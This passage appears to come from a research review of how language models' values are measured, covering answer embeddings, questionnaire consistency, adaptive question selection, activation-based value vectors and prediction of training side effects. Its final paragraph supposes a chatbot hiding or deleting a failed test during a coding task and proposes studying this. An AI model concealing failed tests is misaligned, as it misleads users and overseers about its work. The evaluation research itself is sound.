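| 3,000 | 8.29 | 5.00 | Life, family and friends are inseparable |

After 1,000 steps, the stated view had already reversed, but the centre of Phi-2's answers had moved only about 6% of its eventual distance. An answer about honouring traditions, which at first also included a wish to explore the world, had changed by then to express attachment to traditional practices. Both answers were still in fluent English. By 3,000 steps, the centre had moved a long way and some answers had become clumsy.

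This timing fits imitated style better than a change of values. But the researchers published only three questions with answers from each stage, and the positions in Phi-2's answers to other questions may have changed later. The distances are also hard to interpret. Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 units apart, so the distances must come either from vectors of other lengths or from the two-dimensional plot, where UMAP would have distorted them.

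Phi-2 answers in English, so the preferred answers were presumably English translations from Chinese, while the rejected ones were originally in English. In that case, the training rewarded text that reads like a translation as well as any values typical of the Chinese answers. Researchers could separate these effects by training another copy of Phi-2 on the two models' English answers, with each answer translated into Chinese and back as the preferred version and the original as the rejected one. Both versions would express the same values, so if this copy also moved towards the Chinese reference, translation would explain at least part of the original shift.

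## Are answers a stable guide to a model's values?

UniVaR and HiVES both start from text, so they depend on a model's answers reflecting its values consistently. Some variation is harmless, just as a person who values both family and career will favour each in different situations. Variation is a problem when it comes from things that should not matter, such as the length of the reply.

### Short answers and long ones

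*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compares the values behind five small models' quick choices with those in their longer arguments. It uses 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions and a list of the values behind each action. In one, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status. The values listed for disclosing it include honesty and courage, while those for staying silent include privacy and independence.

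For the short answers, each model picked an action. Nair and Wang scored the values with TrueSkill, an algorithm that rates players in team games. Each value is a player, and the values behind an action form a team. If a model chooses to disclose, honesty and courage gain points while privacy and independence lose them.

For the long answers, the same models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments per dilemma and were told to begin with the values they preferred most. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument. A value scored higher the earlier it first appeared.

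Scores from short and long answers were only weakly correlated. Scores from lists of 5 arguments also agreed poorly with those from lists of 10 or 20. Models tuned to follow instructions or human preferences were somewhat more consistent than their untuned versions. Everyday dilemmas gave more consistent results than opinion-poll questions on topics like crime and automation.

Part of the disagreement may be measurement error. If R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of two measures (how well each would correlate with a repeat of itself), then

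r_observed = r_true × √(R₁ × R₂)

If two measures each have a reliability of 0.5, even identical preferences would show a correlation of only 0.5. Nair and Wang found that OLMo 7B ranked values inconsistently from one long answer to the next, so noise probably explains much of its poor result. All five models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and small models may also be bad at ranking arguments by preference. Current models may be more consistent.

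In the same study, models tended to write more elaborate arguments for the values they ranked low, sometimes because they added objections. Qwen2 7B scored 32.3 for respect and 20.3 for avoiding conflict, and when it argued for avoiding conflict, it added that doing so could erode respect. The amount of text about a value is therefore a poor guide to how much weight a model gives it, and a contrastive loss does not train an embedding encoder to distinguish amount from weight.

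### Do a model's values fit together?

In people, neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle tend to rise and fall together. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) looks for the same pattern in six models, using the 57-item PVQ-RR questionnaire. Each item describes a person, and the model rates from 1 to 6 how similar it is to that person.

They ran the questionnaire 300 times with each of five prompts and calculated how the 19 values correlated across runs. They then mapped the values on a plane, with correlated values close together, and compared the result with a similar map based on 53,472 people. The table shows the mismatch between the two maps when the models answered with some randomness, with zero meaning a perfect fit.

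| Model | Questionnaire only | A surname and title | A character the model wrote | Age, gender, job and hobby | One stated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
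| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Rozen and colleagues conclude that one cannot treat a language model as an individual with coherent priorities. The first column is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A model that gave identical answers in all 300 runs would be perfectly stable, but its values would show no correlations, because correlations need variation. They found that models' answers sometimes hardly varied when the models received only the questionnaire. Their better evidence is that models also gave conflicting answers to items about the same value.

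The average ranking of values was closer to the human ranking. For many combinations of model and prompt, the rank correlation between the two was above 0.8. Benevolence was near the top and power near the bottom. GPT-4 with the plain questionnaire was an exception.

The last column shows the effect of a single instruction. When Rozen and colleagues told a model to answer as someone who cares about, for example, obeying all rules and laws, it also gave higher ratings to neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle and lower ratings to distant ones. The models have evidently learned which values go together in people and can use this to play a consistent character. This is weaker evidence about the values they express when nobody assigns them a character. A sentence in the prompt could also move a model a long way across a value map. UniVaR uses questions that assign no character, so its map describes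 only the models' default behaviour.

### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Asking many questions, as UniVaR's designers did, reduces some of this instability. Suppose that researchers score answers from 0 (self-first) to 100 (community-first), and that each score is

score = v + b + e

Here v is the model's true average leaning, b is a bias that affects every answer, and e is random variation with a standard deviation of σ. If the random parts are independent, the typical error of an average over n answers is

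√(b² + σ²/n)

The table assumes a bias of 10 points, perhaps because every question mentions the community's needs first, and random variation of 20 points.

| Number of answers | Random error | Bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 22.4 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 14.1 |
| 25 | 4 | 10 | 10.8 |
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 10.2 |
| 21,480 | 0.14 | 10 | 10.0 |

After 25 answers, nearly all of the remaining error is bias. Similar questions also reduce random error less than the formula suggests. If the random parts of answers to five paraphrases have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, the five answers reduce random error only as much as about 1.5 independent ones.

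A bias that affects all models equally does not distort comparisons between them. If the order of the options adds 10 points to both ChatGPT's and Aya's scores, the difference between the scores is still correct. But if translation adds 10 points to ChatGPT's score in Chinese and none to its score in English, the gap between the languages is wrong by 10 points, and asking more questions does not correct it. Uneven bias is the more serious problem for UniVaR because its maps compare answers that have gone through different translations.

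The judge that scores the answers can also add bias. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) collected 40 questionnaire answers and 1,440 answers to value conflicts from each of ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-4o generated the questions and rated each answer directly. Kim and colleagues found that such ratings are unstable across judges and wordings. With so many answers, the random error in a model's average should be small, but any bias in GPT-4o's judgment would affect every rating.

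The study's check on GPT-4o would miss such a leaning. On the questionnaire, GPT-4o's scores had an average correlation of 0.874 with the models' self-ratings. Adding one point to every score wouldn't change a correlation, so it can confirm that GPT-4o ranked the answers roughly correctly, but not that its scores were right on average.

### Questions chosen to make models differ

Stable answers can also reveal little, because a question that all chatbots answer the same way cannot distinguish between them. *AdAEM* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many existing tests have this problem because their questions are outdated, generic or already in the models' training data. According to its conference abstract, such tests mostly capture safety values that models share, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

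AdAEM keeps adding automatically generated questions to its set, using an information-theoretic criterion to find questions on which models' answers differ. Duan and colleagues report that their analysis supports the method's validity, and they have released the code and questions.

Mutual information shows how a criterion of this kind can work. For a question q, let M be the model, picked at random, and A its answer. The information that the answer gives about the model is

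I(M; A) = H(A) − H(A | M)

The first term is high when answers vary overall. The second subtracts the variation within each model, so a question gets no credit for answers that are merely random. With two models and a choice between working overtime and delegating, the results could be:

| Question | Model 1 chooses overtime | Model 2 chooses overtime | Total variation, H(A) | Information about the model |
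|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both have the same clear preference | 90% | 90% | 0.47 bits | 0 |
| Both choose at random | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 |
| They have opposite preferences | 90% | 10% | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |

Selecting questions like the last one gives researchers more information per answer, which matters when they pay for every query. It also helps with new models, whose developers may have trained them on the older tests.

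Questions chosen because models answer them differently exaggerate how much the models differ overall. Suppose two chatbots give the same advice on 95 of 100 ordinary dilemmas. On a test made up of the other five, they would disagree every time. Such a test can show where models differ, but not how often a user would notice a difference.

Chance can further exaggerate the differences between models. If two identical models each answered 1,000 two-option questions five times, choosing at random, one would pick the first option at least four more times than the other on about 21 questions. A method that keeps the most divisive questions would keep these. Researchers can correct for this by discarding the answers they used to select the questions and collecting new answers to the questions they kept.

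A criterion based only on information about the model also shares a weakness with UniVaR's training loss. Both reward any difference between models, even one that comes only from their developers' policies on medical advice.

### Reading values from activations

If answers depend so much on the prompt, values may be easier to find in a model's activations. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents ConVA, a method that looks for a direction in the activations for each of Schwartz's ten basic values.

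The researchers needed texts that express a value and texts that express its opposite. When they asked GPT-4o for examples about security, the positive texts were full of words such as "digital" and "financial", and a classifier could have learned to detect those topics instead of the value. So they had GPT-4o rewrite each positive text to express the opposite value while keeping the same situation and sentence structure. In the original dataset, 22 of the 25 most frequent words in the positive texts were not among the 25 most frequent in the negative texts. In the rewritten dataset, only 8 were not.

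About 100 such pairs are enough for one value. Jin and colleagues feed the texts to the model and train a linear classifier on its activations e:

P(e) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·e + b)))

P(e) is the probability that the text expresses the value. The weights w point in the direction along which this probability rises fastest, so the value vector is v = w/‖w‖.

The method can also change a model's answers. It adds the smallest multiple of v that raises the probability to a chosen level P₀:

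ε = (ln(P₀ / (1 − P₀)) − w·e − b) / ‖w‖

Suppose w has length 2 and w·e + b is −1, which gives a probability of 27%. To reach 90%, the method moves the activations by (2.20 + 1)/2 = 1.6 units along v.

Three human judges who checked the results for Llama 2 7B found that the steered answers put the intended value first 79% to 87% of the time, compared with 30% to 43% when Jin and colleagues only told the model to play someone with that value. Steering every answer would damage the model's other abilities, so ConVA first checks whether a question concerns values. On four general-knowledge subjects, the model scored 47.6% without steering, 27.2% with constant steering and 45.5% with the check.

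These results are good evidence that the vectors affect what a model writes about. They do not measure how much priority the unsteered model gives to security, because the classifier is trained only to detect whether a text expresses that value. A model could represent security very clearly and still give it low priority. To estimate the priority, researchers would have to measure the model's activations along v while it answers ordinary dilemmas, and check whether those measurements predict its choices.

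Jin and colleagues also found that some opposing values, such as security and self-direction, have vectors pointing in similar directions. They see this as a difference between how models and people understand values. Another possible explanation is that the vectors share something more general, such as the approving tone GPT-4o uses to describe people acting on a value.

### When one kind of good affects another

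Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether models separate moral goodness from two other kinds of goodness, correct grammar and high price. They described 17 actions, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer drugs, each with four levels of grammatical error. In a second set of sentences, they kept the grammar constant and put a cheap or expensive object in the background, such as a $25 or a $7,500 watch.

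People rated morality and grammar almost independently, with a correlation of only 0.05 between the two sets of ratings, but many models conflated them. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children a grammar score of −3.77, and gave 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water.

| Model | Grammar ratings and human moral ratings | Economic ratings and human moral ratings | Economic ratings and real prices |
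|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |

The figures are correlations. If a model kept the three kinds apart, the first two columns would be close to zero. The closed models did well on grammar. The economic results are harder to interpret because Cho and colleagues compared the models with shop prices rather than with people's ratings of the same sentences. A model asked for a sentence's economic value might reasonably include the value of the donated kidney as well as that of the watch.

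The activations showed a similar overlap. When Cho and colleagues reversed the moral direction inside Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between its economic ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, while its ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, did not change. Moral information had apparently been interfering with some of the model's other judgments, but grammar and price hardly affected its moral ratings.

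In value vectors, a direction labelled "security" may also encode a general distinction between good and bad. Text encoders may have the same problem. Cho and colleagues found entanglement in embedding models from the GPT and Gemini families, even though closed chatbots from those families had kept morality and grammar apart. They did not test UniVaR, HiVES or the encoders these started from.

### Which values move together in training?

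The strongest case for activations comes from the October 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, who compared how well five ways of representing a value predict the side effects of training. They trained copies of Olmo and Qwen on 49 of the 66 values listed in Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and avoiding unnecessary padding. They then measured the effects of each training run on all 66.

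If a model acts on a value at an average rate of a before training and a′ afterwards, the effect is

G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if a′ ≥ a, and G = (a′ − a)/a if a′ < a

For example, if training on honest feedback raises a model's score for avoiding padding from 0.40 to 0.55, the effect is 0.15/0.60 = 0.25. If the score falls to 0.30 instead, the effect is −0.25.

| Representation | How Liu and colleagues made it | Needs the model's weights |
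|---|---|---|
| Description embedding | Encode the written definition of the value | No |
| Behavioural embedding | Encode replies for and against the value, and subtract | No |
| Weight steering | Train one copy on each kind of reply, and subtract the weights | Yes |
| Persona vector | Subtract the average activations for the two kinds of reply | Yes |
| Gradient direction | Find how the activations would have to move for the model to prefer the supporting replies | Yes |

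For each representation, they calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of values and checked whether similar values had larger effects on each other. Persona vectors and gradient directions did best on this test.

The best rank correlation with the measured effects is 0.45, compared with 0.05 for description embeddings, but it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the ranks. The theoretical maximum correlation is about 0.89, because a similarity is the same in both directions while training effects are not. In an earlier stage of the project, described in *may research note*, persona vectors reached about 0.32. The more practical ceiling used there was about 0.63, which came from training another model and using its results as the prediction. In the October study, the effects in different experiments had an average correlation of 0.76, so training another model still predicts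 the effects much better than any of the vectors do.

Those experiments also show that relations between values are not fixed. How a change in one value affected others depended more on the training method than on the model. When Liu and colleagues trained different models by the same method, the effects had correlations of 0.87 to 0.94. The correlations fell to between 0.58 and 0.69 when they compared preference training with training on written answers, even within one model.

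The vectors also helped predict how stable a model's answers would be. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 64 sets of six values. They then inserted a reply that violated one of the trained values into a conversation, had the user ask for more, and checked whether the model returned to its values. Models trained on sets of values with more similar persona vectors were more likely to return to them, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' descriptions had no clear relation to the result (0.12).

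In another test, Liu and colleagues used persona vectors to sort 266 values from real conversations with Claude into four groups, named attunement, rigour, stewardship and integrity. These groups matched the training effects better than 16 categories based on theories of human values did. This supports the UniVaR team's suspicion that theories of human values fit language models imperfectly. But when Liu and colleagues repeated the sorting with a different model, the agreement between the two sets of groups was only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, so the new groups are no more stable as a set of axes.

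All of these tests concern vectors for named values, not embeddings of a model's answers. A persona vector for honesty can help predict what else will change if a developer trains a model to be more honest, but it does not measure how honest the model is now. Liu and colleagues did not test UniVaR or HiVES, but researchers could add them to the same comparison. They could use each to encode the replies for and against a value, take the difference, and check whether the resulting vectors predict the training effects better than those from an ordinary sentence encoder.

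### Closed weights and real conduct

Outside researchers cannot compute persona vectors for ChatGPT and Claude because the models' weights are closed. Comparing activations across models is also difficult because their coordinates do not correspond. Liu and colleagues instead compared the similarities between values within each model, and found that these had an average correlation of 0.84 across models and training methods. This method can show that two models relate honesty to tact in the same way, but not which is more honest.

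Activations also depend on the prompt. According to *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, the vector for a trait such as assertiveness changes when a model plays a different character, so tools built on the default assistant may work less well. Reading activations therefore does not remove the problem that Rozen and colleagues found in questionnaires.

The activation methods depend on answers in another way, since researchers use answers to check them. Jin and colleagues judged their vectors by the text models wrote when steered with them. Liu and colleagues used a single language model, Qwen3.6 27B, to label the preference data, write the test scenarios and judge the responses. If it misjudges what counts as honest feedback, the same error could affect both the training and the test.

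Answers and activations would be better evidence if researchers checked them against what models do when they act for a user. A chatbot may tell people to admit their mistakes and then hide a failed test while writing software. Cho and colleagues list the link between internal values and agents' choices as a major subject for future work. Researchers could study this link by giving the same models dilemmas in conversation and matching tasks with real tools, such as a coding job in which the model can either report a failed test or delete it. They could then compare how well UniVaR embeddings, named value scores and activations predict which models report the failure.
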